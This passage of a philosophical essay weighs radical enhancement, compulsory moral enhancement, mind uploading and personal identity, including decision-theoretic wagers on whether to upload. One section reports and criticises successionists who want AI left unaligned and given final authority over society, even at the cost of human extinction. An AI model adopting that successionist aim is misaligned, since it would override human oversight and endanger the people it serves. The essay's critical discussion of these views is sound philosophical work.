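Blackford doubts that radical enhancement would usually create a new species. The barriers Agar describes are mostly psychological. People who never aged might marry among themselves, as wealthy people in Hollywood do, but they could still have children with other people. A memory implant would not stop Ines from having children with Jonas. An uploaded mind has no body to reproduce with, so the third premise is much stronger against uploading than against augmentation.

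Blackford also denies that remaining human is one of the things humans value. Many people resent ageing and the limits of their minds, and Agar himself grants that humans want longer lives and greater abilities. But he worries that people who gained these would lose other things they value, such as their attachment to the people they now love. Ines should take that worry seriously, but most of the loss would be hers, so it is mainly a reason for her to reconsider.

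Blackford does agree with Agar on the need for caution. Nobody has yet gone through a radical enhancement, so Ines has no one to ask what it is like. Blackford would reach radical enhancement only through moderate steps, pausing to assess the results after each, and would avoid any change that weakened people's empathy for one another.

The sociologist James Hughes was one of four transhumanists whom Agar's book set out to refute. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) now accepts much of Agar's argument but applies it to machine minds. He argues that nothing obliges people to create beings that would replace or govern them, which he thinks AI companies are trying to do. Enhanced humans arrive one at a time, through medical systems that a democracy can regulate. Hughes pictures a dementia patient who receives a brain implant and later genetic treatment against ageing,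 but who still votes, pays taxes, grieves and is someone's daughter. A machine mind would have no such ties, and machine minds could vary far more than anything mammals have evolved. Hughes therefore proposes "a conservative immigration policy for machines", under which a democratic state would decide whether self-willed AI emerges at all and would extend its legal status only as it earned people's trust.

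Hughes relies heavily on enhancement being gradual. Agar had already answered that point in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* by observing that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly. A gradual change can still end badly, but it gives people time to see where it is leading, if they keep the judgement to notice and the power to stop. Dementia takes away both, and a badly designed merger might too.

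Hughes's examples are also too easy, because glasses, statins and a prosthesis for dementia are treatments or modest improvements, which Agar accepts. Merging is a harder case for Hughes. A merged person would be a citizen with a family, but would do much of their thinking in a machine of the kind he wants to keep out. Officials could not apply the immigration policy to the machine without examining the citizen's mind.

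Even so, Hughes has found that Agar's argument supports a ban on creating new kinds of being much better than it supports a ban on people changing themselves. Agar separates racism, which harms people who exist, from what he calls "mere existential prejudice" against beings who are still theoretical. A machine mind that nobody builds is not harmed, but a ban on self-modification would take something from Ines, who already exists.

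### Equality, authorship and gifts

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in the 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future* that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. He uses the name Factor X for the essential human quality that remains when wealth, looks, talent and all other differences between people are set aside. It combines reason, moral choice and emotion, among other things, and he thinks it can't be reduced to any one of them. People who denied rights to women or to enslaved people often claimed, falsely, that these groups lacked something essential. After radical enhancement, a similar claim about unaltered people could be factually true.

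An essay in Gizmodo calls this a fictional history, in which people granted one another rights simply because they recognised a common biology. It adds that almost all proposed posthumans could communicate with ordinary people. The historical point is fair, but Fukuyama could be wrong about how people won their rights and still be right about what justifies them. A bigger problem for him is that human abilities already vary enormously, yet more capable people don't get extra votes. If Factor X survives that variation, he needs to explain how much extra memory would destroy it. Whether a state could keep very unequal minds politically equal depends on its institutions as well as on biology.

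The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that people whose parents had chosen their genes might be unable to see themselves as directing their own lives, or as the equals of those who designed them. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he points out that children can argue with their upbringing and later reject it, but cannot do the same with a genome. Nick Bostrom's 2005 article "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" answers such worries by arguing that better health and wider talents open more paths through life than they close, and that a child whose genes come from chance has not chosen them either.

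Ines is an adult and is not designing anyone else, so Habermas gives no reason to stop her. His concern about authorship would apply to an adult who merged with an AI that its makers kept adjusting. It would also give Jonas a strong objection to anyone who wanted to redesign him for the public good.

Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. His 2007 book *The Case against Perfection* describes it as a drive to master everything about oneself, which leaves no room to appreciate talents as gifts. This also harms society. People are willing to share the burden of bad luck partly because nobody chose their own weaknesses. Once people can choose their talents, the successful have less reason to feel fortunate, and others can blame the unsuccessful for their position, as employers might blame Jonas for his unaided memory. That is a good reason to protect him, but banning Ines's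 implant is only one way to do so, and it would place a heavy burden on her.

Bostrom answers arguments that appeal to nature's gifts by saying that some of those gifts, such as cancer and dementia, are poisoned. This reply works against anyone who thinks people should accept whatever nature gives them, but it is weaker against Sandel, who supports medicine that restores health.

Catholic teaching also treats human life as a gift, but from God. The International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, criticises transhumanism at length in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It calls the hope of achieving immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant", and it regards the posthumanist wish to dissolve the boundary between humans and machines as a kind of escapism. It adds that such dreams take no account of the power of markets and leave less real freedom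 to people with few opportunities. However, the Commission does not ask people to resign themselves to every human limitation.

The Commission holds that dignity comes from God and nobody earns it. It also holds that each person has the task of freely shaping the identity they have received. If so, Jonas cannot lose his dignity by falling behind, and it is hard to see how Ines could lose hers by getting ahead. The account is mainly guidance on how people should use their freedom.

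Pope Leo XIV wrote in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of a duty "to remain profoundly human". The journalist Sigal Samuel quotes this passage in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), but finds it insufficient as a guide to the future because humans have never stayed the same. Farming, for example, changed the shape of their jaws. Delio, writing from within the Church, objects in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* that "remain" is too small an answer for the tradition the encyclical invokes.

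### A treaty to preserve the species

In their 2002 article "Protecting the Endangered Human", George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who work on law and bioethics, proposed a treaty requiring states that signed it to make it a crime to start a pregnancy by cloning, or with an embryo whose inheritable genes had been deliberately changed. Their main reason was the risk of mass killing. Posthumans might come to see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might attack first because they feared this. The article compares species-altering experiments to weapons of mass destruction.

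Even a follower of Mill could accept this argument, because it is about harm to others. But the treaty covers much less than the argument does. It would not cover Ines's implant, because she would not pass it on to her children. Nor does it cover merging or uploading, although an uploaded mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one might be far more dangerous than a child with edited genes.

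Bostrom replies that any society runs some risk of one group enslaving or killing another. Modern societies guard against this with laws and institutions, which already protect people of very different abilities from one another. He also expects enhanced and unenhanced people to form an overlapping range rather than two separate groups. If so, slow and widely shared augmentation would be fairly safe. These arguments are much less reassuring about a small group that suddenly got far ahead. A treaty might not prevent that, because the group could work in a country that had refused to sign.

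### Is the present human condition the best one?

People often oppose a change simply because they are used to things as they are. Bostrom and Toby Ord offered a way to check for this in their 2006 article "The Reversal Test". They suggested asking people who think it would be bad to increase some human characteristic whether it would be good to reduce it.

Take memory. Suppose a critic says that a 10 per cent improvement in everyone's memory would make life worse, because people would dwell on old grievances. The same critic would probably also reject a 10 per cent reduction, because people would forget names and promises. Let *m*₀ be the present level of memory and *V*(*m*) be how well life goes at level *m*. The critic then believes that

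*V*(1.1*m*₀) < *V*(*m*₀) and *V*(0.9*m*₀) < *V*(*m*₀).

If there is a single best level of memory, it must lie within a tenth of the level people have now. That would be a surprising coincidence, because natural selection shaped memory to help people reproduce in conditions very unlike modern ones, not to make their lives go as well as possible. So the critic has to explain why the present level is so good. They might point to the risks of the procedure or the difficulty of adjusting to it.

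A second version of the test removes some of those explanations. In this version, a chemical in the water is about to damage everyone's memory, and doctors prevent this with a permanent treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, and memory rises above its old level. Hardly anyone would want to damage their brain to return to that level. Anyone who would keep the improvement in this case can object only to something about how people would get it, not to the improvement itself.

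The test is a weak objection to Agar's view, though, because he accepts small improvements. Suppose people could have memories a hundred times better than today's. Someone can reject both that and memories a hundred times worse while believing only that the best level lies somewhere in between, and the range is so wide that this would be no coincidence. Life might improve as memory improved, then get worse once people could no longer forget anything or find ordinary conversation interesting.

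On another view, preferring the present is not a mistake. Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* considers the idea that people should give some preference to the values in their current way of being, even if enhancement promises significant goods. A family may want to keep an old house without believing it is the best one on the market. This idea makes sense of Jonas's decision to stay as he is, but it would not justify making Ines stay as she is.

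### Compulsory moral enhancement

The best-known argument for forcing people to change comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who set it out in a 2008 article, "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement", and developed it in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. They argue that it is much easier to do great harm than great good, and that technology is putting mass killing within reach of small groups. Making people cleverer could speed this up. Human morality evolved in small communities, so people care much more about those near them than about strangers or future generations. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education alone can correct this in time, so they want research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

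The 2008 article suggested that safe treatments of this sort should be obligatory, like schooling or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer. Volunteers might be scarce, since very few students in the survey Sandberg cites wanted to enhance their own kindness.

A simple calculation shows why the number of dangerous people matters so much. If *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

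1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand such people and about 63 per cent with a million. Suppose the larger society makes moral enhancement compulsory, and the treatment works perfectly on 99 per cent of people. If the other 10,000 are no worse than average, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. But if nearly all of the original danger came from those 10,000, the risk stays close to 63 per cent. Persson and Savulescu argue for compulsion on the grounds that the most dangerous people would avoid the treatment, but those people would also work hardest to evade the law.

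Nobody has a suitable treatment anyway. Persson and Savulescu pointed to oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, but later experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it could make people favour their own group. A drug that made soldiers more loyal to one another would not make the world safer. Officials would also have to decide what counts as moral improvement, and they would have the same defects as everyone else. Persson and Savulescu recognise this problem, but it remains.

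John Harris, a philosopher who supports other kinds of enhancement, objects that people need the freedom to do wrong, since there is no virtue in doing what one could not have avoided. Persson and Savulescu answer that some people are already much kinder than others without being any less free. That is a good answer for a treatment that only strengthens sympathy, but it is less convincing for the "God Machine" they imagine in another article, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes them when someone is about to decide to commit murder or another grave wrong. They think this loss of freedom might be worth accepting. A superintelligence could perhaps do something similar.

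The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if moral enhancement is to be compulsory, governments should carry it out in secret. Cognitive liberty rules this out almost by definition. Secrecy would also leave people unable to complain if the treatment went wrong.

A government has less intrusive ways to prevent a catastrophe than compulsory treatment. It could restrict access to dangerous pathogens, monitor the laboratories that handle them, and stockpile vaccines. Advanced AI may make attacks easier, but it may also improve these defences. Persson and Savulescu's argument would justify compulsion only if such measures had failed or clearly would fail, and if the treatment reached the people who would otherwise carry out attacks.

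### Making way for better minds

Successionists believe that AI should inherit the world, even if humanity dies out as a result. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", which Samuel attended for Vox. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries the flame now, but he thinks AI might carry it much further and have experiences better than any human could imagine. Successionists therefore think it wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values. They favour giving AI systems final authority over the direction of society.

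The people Samuel met disagreed about what should happen to humans. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then to control its own evolution. He expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if nobody survived. He said AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in some sense.

Samuel reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and concludes that this is no longer a fringe view. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. But some powerful people have made similar remarks. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", the same image Altman used in 2017. *Would the Singularity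 Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) says many people understood Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace humanity.

The successionists have a serious argument. If happiness is equally good whoever has it, it is not obvious why a universe full of blissful machines would be worse than a planet of people who live with aches and pains. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for opposing a future run by digital minds.

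Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Blackford raises a related objection to Ted Chu, who argues in his 2014 book *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* that humanity must create "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward. Chu does not believe in a personal God who could have commanded this. Blackford asks where the obligation comes from, given that most humans do not want this future and would not be part of it. These replies will not persuade someone who believes that some things are good from no particular point of view. They also leave open the possibility that conscious machines would be valuable to themselves, in which case their interests would count too.

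A better objection accepts that a world of machines might be better but denies that this entitles anyone to bring it about. For example, a family may not evict Jonas from his house just because they would enjoy it more than he does. Hughes can hardly be accused of speciesism, since he has argued for more than thirty years that personhood matters more than species. He still insists that welcoming new members to the moral community does not require letting them kill or subjugate the existing ones.

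Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates three views of human extinction. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what the world would lose. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to be gone. Successionists need something like the pro-extinctionist view, but even a pro-extinctionist can believe it would be wrong to kill eight billion people.

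They also need the successor to be conscious, which nobody knows how to verify. If it had no experiences, the handover would put out the flame that Faggella wants to protect. The researcher's consolation does not solve this problem, because human writing can survive on a disk without anyone to experience anything.

### Which arguments could overrule a person?

An argument can show that a choice is unwise without showing that anyone may prevent it. Danaher draws this distinction in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he examines the claim that seeking ever more control over themselves leads people to value things only for being better than something else. If this is true, enhancement may make their lives worse, but it could still be permissible.

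Species relativism, Sandel's appreciation of gifts and most of the Catholic case are reasons of this kind. They may persuade Ines to leave her memory alone, but they would not justify forcing her to, because she may reject the values they depend on and would suffer most of the loss herself. Nor would the reversal test justify forcing Jonas to change his memory. It may show that he has no good reason to think his present memory is ideal, but people are entitled to keep a less than ideal memory.

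The arguments that could justify overruling someone are about serious harm to others. They include Agar's fear of posthuman power, Fukuyama's fear for equal rights, the treaty's argument about mass killing, and Persson and Savulescu's argument about catastrophe. Their supporters would still have to show that the danger is likely, that restricting the particular modification would reduce it, and that no milder measure would work. Nobody has shown this for a memory implant. It would be easier to show for a small group secretly merging with a superintelligence, and a government might reasonably stop them. A ban on building an uncontrollable machine mind would be easier still to justify, since it would not require control over anyone's body or brain.

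Compulsion needs stronger evidence than a ban does. If a ban on memory implants turns out to be a mistake, Ines can campaign against it with her mind unchanged, and a later government can lift it. If compulsory moral enhancement turns out to be a mistake, Jonas and the officials who ordered it may no longer be able to recognize the mistake.

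## Does the person who uploads or merges survive?

Unlike someone who regrets a memory implant, a person who died in a brain scanner could not complain about it. The upload would remember walking into the clinic and would probably report that the procedure had gone well.

In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his brain into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he climbs out of the scanner in his old body, still ill. The android takes over his name and property, and Jake goes to live out his days in the company's colony on the Moon. In her book *Artificial You*, excerpted in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the story to argue against the idea that copying people can save them. If the scan had destroyed Jake's brain, only the android would have been left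 to say whether Jake had survived.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so lawmakers may one day have to decide whether a clinic can use them on living people. If an upload is only a copy, the scan kills the patient, and a clinic that sells it as survival misleads its customers. But if the upload is the same person, a ban would stop the clinic from saving dying patients. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth worries about this second mistake in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, where he imagines people in the future wondering why their grandparents refused the procedure.

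### Would the upload be conscious?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the question of survival in two. Would the upload be conscious, and would it be the same person? An upload could be conscious and still be someone else, as an identical twin is. An upload without any experiences would just be a machine that talked like the customer. If the copy is technically perfect, then

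*P*(survival) = *P*(conscious) × *P*(same person, if conscious).

Someone who puts these at 80 and 50 per cent should put their chance of survival at 40 per cent.

Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and supports it with a thought experiment in which tiny devices replace a woman's neurons one at a time. Each device responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so her behaviour never changes and she keeps saying that she is conscious. If she is no longer conscious by the end, her consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually. A sudden loss would mean that it had depended on a single neuron, or even part of one. A gradual loss would mean that at some stage she saw only in grey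 while sincerely describing bright colours. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that she most likely stays conscious.

Agar's *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) describes how the loss could go unnoticed. Alzheimer's patients often discover that they have lost an ability only when they fail at a task. If a device took over each ability as it disappeared, they would never fail, and their minds could shrink without their knowing. Agar draws on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. Chalmers has shown that an unnoticed loss would be very strange, but accepts that it is logically possible.

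Schneider hopes that experiments could help. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) proposes a "chip test", in which doctors replace tissue in a region that supports consciousness with a chip and ask patients whether any part of their experience has gone. If a patient reported losing colour vision, that would be good evidence that the chip had failed. Noticing no change would be much weaker evidence that it had worked, because a chip that copied all of the tissue's effects would also copy the patient's reports.

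### What makes someone the same person?

Even if an upload is conscious, it might be a copy of the original person and not the same individual, just as two copies of a novel can match in every letter and yet one can burn without the other. Theories of personal identity are attempts to specify what makes a later person the same individual as an earlier one, and not just someone exactly similar.

On bodily theories, a person is a living organism or a brain. Sauchelli describes the version that the philosopher Derek Parfit considered best, on which a person continues as long as enough of the same functioning brain does, provided that it does not split. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that people are material things, which can exchange their matter bit by bit, as bodies constantly do, but not all at once. A scan moves only information, so on this view it cannot move a person,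 just as a telegraph cannot send a shoe. The argument is strong if people are nothing more than their bodies, but critics deny this because most people who hope to survive hope to keep their memories, attachments and character.

On psychological theories, a later person is the same as an earlier one if their memories, beliefs and character depend on the earlier person's in the right way. Uploading then looks like survival, but the same scan could be run on two computers. Both uploads would have an equal claim to be the original, and one person cannot be two people. Defenders usually add that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch. Olson objects that under this rule he would cease to exist if Martians secretly scanned his brain and ran the copy, even though nothing had happened to his body. Another proposal is that the person survives as whichever candidate is closest to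 the original. Jake would then be the android if his old body had died in the scanner, but not if it had survived. It is odd for Jake's survival to depend on what happens to a different body.

Narrative theories, such as those of the philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, hold that people need not only psychological connections but also a story that makes sense of their lives as a whole. An upload that took up Ines's plans and regrets as its own could meet this condition, but one that thought a million times faster and soon found her life uninteresting might not. Merging could also affect who writes the story. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which are wearable cameras with software that edits their pictures into a story, and suggest that these could turn autobiography into biography. An AI that explained Ines's life to her from inside her own head would raise this problem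 more sharply. But narrative theories do not solve the copying problem, since two uploads could both continue the same story.

### Does identity matter, and can it branch?

Parfit drew a more radical conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his Branch-Line Case, a machine on Earth scans him and a replica wakes up on Mars, but the original remains on Earth with only a few days to live. The two can talk to each other, so they are two people. Parfit nevertheless denied that the original's prospect was nearly as bad as death. He thought that what matters is relation R, which *What Matters in Survival* defines as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. A person can have this relation to two successors but cannot be identical to both.

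Few people can feel this way about their own death, and Parfit (1987) admitted that even he would find the view hard to believe. Olson tests it with an example in which kidnappers will scan you harmlessly, create an upload, and then torture either the upload or the person who still has your body. A purely selfish person would readily choose to have the upload tortured. If relation R were all that mattered, they should not care which one they chose. Olson concedes that his reaction might be mistaken, but Parfit's defenders need to explain why almost everyone shares it.

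Michael Cerullo, who regards uploading as a way to extend life, thinks a person can survive in more than one successor. On his theory of branching identity, a stream of consciousness continues in every successor that has at least half of the original's psychological structure. He draws on evidence from brain surgery. Patients can survive the removal of either hemisphere, and when surgeons instead cut the main connection between the hemispheres, Cerullo believes that two streams of consciousness result. He argues that if either half could have continued the person alone, it should still do so when the other half is working too. Carboncopies published a defence of the same view in 2023, for the case of someone who stays awake during a harmless scan.

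Two things identical to a third must be identical to each other, yet after a harmless scan, Ines might be asleep in Oslo while her upload argued a case in Madrid. Cerullo avoids this contradiction by claiming continuity of consciousness rather than strict identity. That brings him close to Parfit, who could already say that Ines has what matters in both successors without saying that both are her. Worryingly, Cerullo also recommends destroying the brain during the scan, so that no successor is left in a body that will only age and die. But if both successors would really have been Ines, that is a reason to keep both, and the decades her body could have lived would still have value.

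The table sets out what each theory implies, assuming that the upload is conscious.

| Theory | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the original alive | Gradual replacement of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The person dies | The original survives and the upload is someone else | The person dies once too little of the brain remains |
| Psychological | The person survives | Disputed, because there are two candidates | The person survives |
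| Narrative | The person survives if the upload continues their story | Disputed, because both continue the story | The person survives if the story holds together |
| Parfit | About as good as survival | The person has what matters in both | About as good as survival |
| Branching identity | The person survives | The person survives as both | The person survives |

### Chalmers's case for gradual replacement

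Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest way to upload. Imagine that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. Call the result after *n* months Dave*ₙ*. The argument runs:

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
2. If each is the same person as the one before, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

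Anyone who rejects the first premise has to identify a month in which a 1 per cent change killed Dave. Chalmers can then divide that month's work into smaller steps, until they have to say that changing a single neuron killed him. Dave could also stay awake throughout, and Chalmers regards an unbroken stream of consciousness as very strong evidence that a person has survived.

He then speeds the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, and then seconds. An instant replacement is the limit of this series, which gives some reason to think Dave could survive a destructive scan too. Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If a scan leaves Dave's body alive, the upload is surely not Dave, and it is hard to see how destroying the body could turn the upload into him. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive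 scans but would hesitate before having one.

The best objection to the gradual argument is that many small steps can add up to a large change even if no single step seems to matter, as when a heap of sand is removed grain by grain. Perhaps Dave₅₀ is only partly Dave, and the treatment kills him by degrees. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be killing everyone by degrees. This reply is less persuasive against a bodily theory, because ordinary replacement leaves a living brain and the treatment does not.

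Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind could be transmitted to a computer only if it were an abstract object, like the text of a book, and that Chalmers does not treat minds as abstract. Olson adds that a person wakes up, thinks and falls asleep, while an abstract pattern, like the number seventeen, cannot do anything.

Even if Chalmers is right that a person would survive gradual replacement, customers may not benefit for a long time. The method needs a device that can learn what a living neuron does and then take its place, and this must be repeated for billions of neurons. Slicing and scanning a dead brain is much closer to being possible, but its customers have the least reason to expect to survive.

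### Schneider's warning about merging

Many people who want to merge with AI are what Schneider calls patternists. They think a person is the pattern of computation the brain carries out, so the same person could run on silicon. Schneider objects that Jake and the android share a pattern but are two people. A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. That would make the Jake who went from the scanner to the Moon the real one, but it would also mean that no upload made by scanning is the person who was scanned.

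Merging does not require a scan, but the person might still die. Turner and Schneider imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If people are brains, the customer dies at some point during the move. If people are patterns, the customer might survive the move, but Merge also enhances the customer, and large enough changes to memory and personality could destroy the pattern. Since nobody knows which properties a person must keep to survive, Schneider concludes that people who enhance themselves radically might end their own lives without realising it.

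The weakness of this argument is that Schneider does not say how much change is too much. *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that patternism provides no principled way to draw the line, even with a continuity requirement added. Most people change enormously between the ages of six and sixty, yet nobody thinks the child has died. Unless Schneider can explain why five years of enhancement is worse than fifty-four years of ordinary change, her argument supports caution about merging but does not show that merging kills the person.

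Turner and Schneider still give good practical advice when they recommend devices that supplement healthy brain tissue over devices that replace it. On a bodily theory, Ines would survive an implant that left her brain intact. She would also survive on a psychological theory if the implant left most of her memories and character alone.

### The survival wager

Perhaps people could decide without settling the philosophy. Suppose that Ines, now in middle age, has 40 years left. A clinic offers a destructive scan and an upload that will run for 10,000 years. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the upload would be her. Her expected years of life are

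0.05 × 10,000 = 500 if she uploads, and 40 if she refuses.

On these figures she should accept any chance above 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent.

But nobody has measured the 5 per cent. A surgeon can count how many patients survive an operation, whereas every successful upload would claim to have survived, whether it had or not. Surveys of philosophers can't supply the figure either, because they measure how many philosophers find each view convincing, not how often uploading works. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that people would survive teleportation into new matter, and 31 per cent that they would die. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a later survey that asked about uploading, in which a little over half favoured death and a little over a quarter favoured survival. If Ines changed her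 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, she would expect 10 years from uploading and should refuse, and no evidence could show which figure was better.

A large enough payoff also outweighs any doubt about survival. If the clinic promised a million years, Ines should accept a 1 in 25,000 chance of surviving. The clinic could then answer any objection she raised by promising more years, without giving her any better reason to think she would survive.

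One response is that a huge reward may be worth much less to a person than its size suggests. Agar argues this about the greater mental powers that uploading might bring, comparing them with money. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the expected winnings are the same. Extra years of life might work the same way, though Agar does not claim this. Suppose that the value of *y* more years is ln(1 + *y*), a curve that flattens as *y* grows. Refusing is then worth about 3.7 and uploading only 0.05 × 9.2, or about 0.5. This change in how years are valued is enough to raise the chance that Ines should demand from 0.4 per cent to about 40 per cent.

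Agar argues against uploading with a wager of his own. He is unsure whether a computer can be conscious, and he thinks that even a 20 per cent chance that it cannot makes uploading irrational. People with access to uploading will probably also have medicine that lets them live for centuries, so they will have a lot to lose. He makes a possible exception for the terminally ill. Neil Levy's reply, *Searle's wager*, points out that a rule against doing anything that might cause death would forbid far too much. Agar can answer that 20 per cent is a large risk, but his argument still works only if the benefits of uploading are modest. On the curve above, an 80 per cent chance of living 10,000 years is worth slightly more than the certainty of living 1,000. Agar therefore also relies on his familiar worry about lost attachments.

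Waiting is a better answer than either gamble. If Ines lives out her 40 years and then uploads, her expected total is 40 + 500 = 540 years. She might lose the opportunity through an accident or dementia, so let *q* be the chance that a good scan is still possible at the end. Waiting is better when

40 + 500*q* > 500,

which means when *q* is above 92 per cent. If she were 50 per cent confident in uploading, *q* would have to be above 99.2 per cent, because she would have more to lose. Good methods of preserving brains soon after death would make these conditions easier to meet. Someone with early dementia has a real reason to go sooner, but a healthy person gives up very little by waiting, and the clinic may have a better scanner by then.

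All these calculations assume that it matters whether the later years are Ines's own. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that this assumption causes trouble for people who want to upload. Uploading could save them only if a person is a pattern. But if Parfit is right, a person who is only a pattern has no special reason to care about personal survival. Ines would then have less reason to pay for an upload of herself in particular.

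### Rules for a question that may stay open

Governments will need rules before philosophers agree, and some rules are reasonable whichever theory is true. Turner and Schneider want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. They suggest that customers first talk to a specialist, as patients do in genetic counselling. For a destructive scan, the counsellor should work independently of the clinic and tell customers plainly that, on several serious theories, the procedure will kill them. The clinic should not be allowed to advertise survival as a fact or use testimonials from its uploads as proof.

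Disclosure will become more important as uploads become familiar. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who have gradually uploaded, doubts about their survival will seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right that people will react this way, but the uploads would seem just as normal if the original people had not survived.

Regulators should also prefer procedures that keep the original alive. Implants that work alongside brain tissue should face fewer restrictions than implants that replace it, and clinics should offer destructive scans only to people who have died or are about to. Healthy people would lose little under these rules, for the same reason that Ines loses little by waiting. A scan that spared the brain would be better still, but nobody has a scanner that could record enough detail from outside the skull. If someone builds one, courts should refuse to enforce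 contracts like Jake's, in which a person signs away the original's legal identity before he knows whether he will be the original or the copy.

The upload's legal status should not depend on whether it is the same person as the customer. Treating it as the customer or as the customer's heir would assume an answer to whether the customer survived. When two companies merge, the new company takes on their debts and contracts without a court having to decide whether it is the same company as either of them. An upload could similarly become a legal successor. The register would record the end of the biological life separately, and the customer would state beforehand which property and duties should pass to the upload. The customer's spouse could decide whether the marriage continued, and life insurers would have to specify in advance whether a destructive scan counted as a death.

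Responsibility for past acts needs its own rule, or someone could commit fraud and escape the consequences by uploading. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* offers a theory of identity based on the difference between a type and its tokens, as when the word "law" printed twice is one word in two places. Two uploads might likewise be two tokens of one person, and both could then be held responsible for what that person did before the scan. A legislature could adopt the liability rule without adopting the theory. While the original is alive, the simplest default is for them to keep their property, marriage and name. The upload would need its own money and legal identity, and protection against deletion and abuse, because it may be conscious whether or not it is the same person as the original.

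## Can anyone choose well between kinds of mind?

Suppose Ines could be certain of surviving an upload. She would still have to decide whether the new life would be better than her present one, and she has only had one kind of mind to judge with.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) that the usual way of deciding fails for choices like this. In her main example, Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. You knew he was coming, so you have toured castles in Romania and talked to his minions, who think the choice is easy. A friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting is now a vampire. He is sure you would be happy as one, but he can't explain why, because only vampires can understand it. Dracula will not make the offer again, and you could not change back.

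Becoming a vampire would give you a kind of experience that no description can convey, just as no description conveys blue to someone who has never seen colour. It would also permanently change what you care about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her everyday examples include having a child and joining the military. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have such an experience. Uploading and merging would almost certainly be transformative. Ines's memory implant might not be, because she already knows what remembering is like and would mostly be doing more of it.

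### Where expected value breaks down

The survival wager used the standard decision method, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. This works well when people are unsure what will happen but know how much they would like each outcome. It fails for uploading because Ines does not know how much she would like life as an upload. The value of that life depends partly on what it is like to live it, which she cannot find out beforehand. She also has two sets of values to choose from, the ones she has now and the ones she would have afterwards. Refusing does not avoid the problem, because she does not know what she would be missing.

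Some philosophers think they can solve the first problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they cannot describe. Looking is rational because a person can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes a similar point with invented figures about adopting a child. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60 per cent rate it at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. Someone who knows nothing more about how they would react can use these percentages as probabilities. The expected value of becoming a parent is then

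0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

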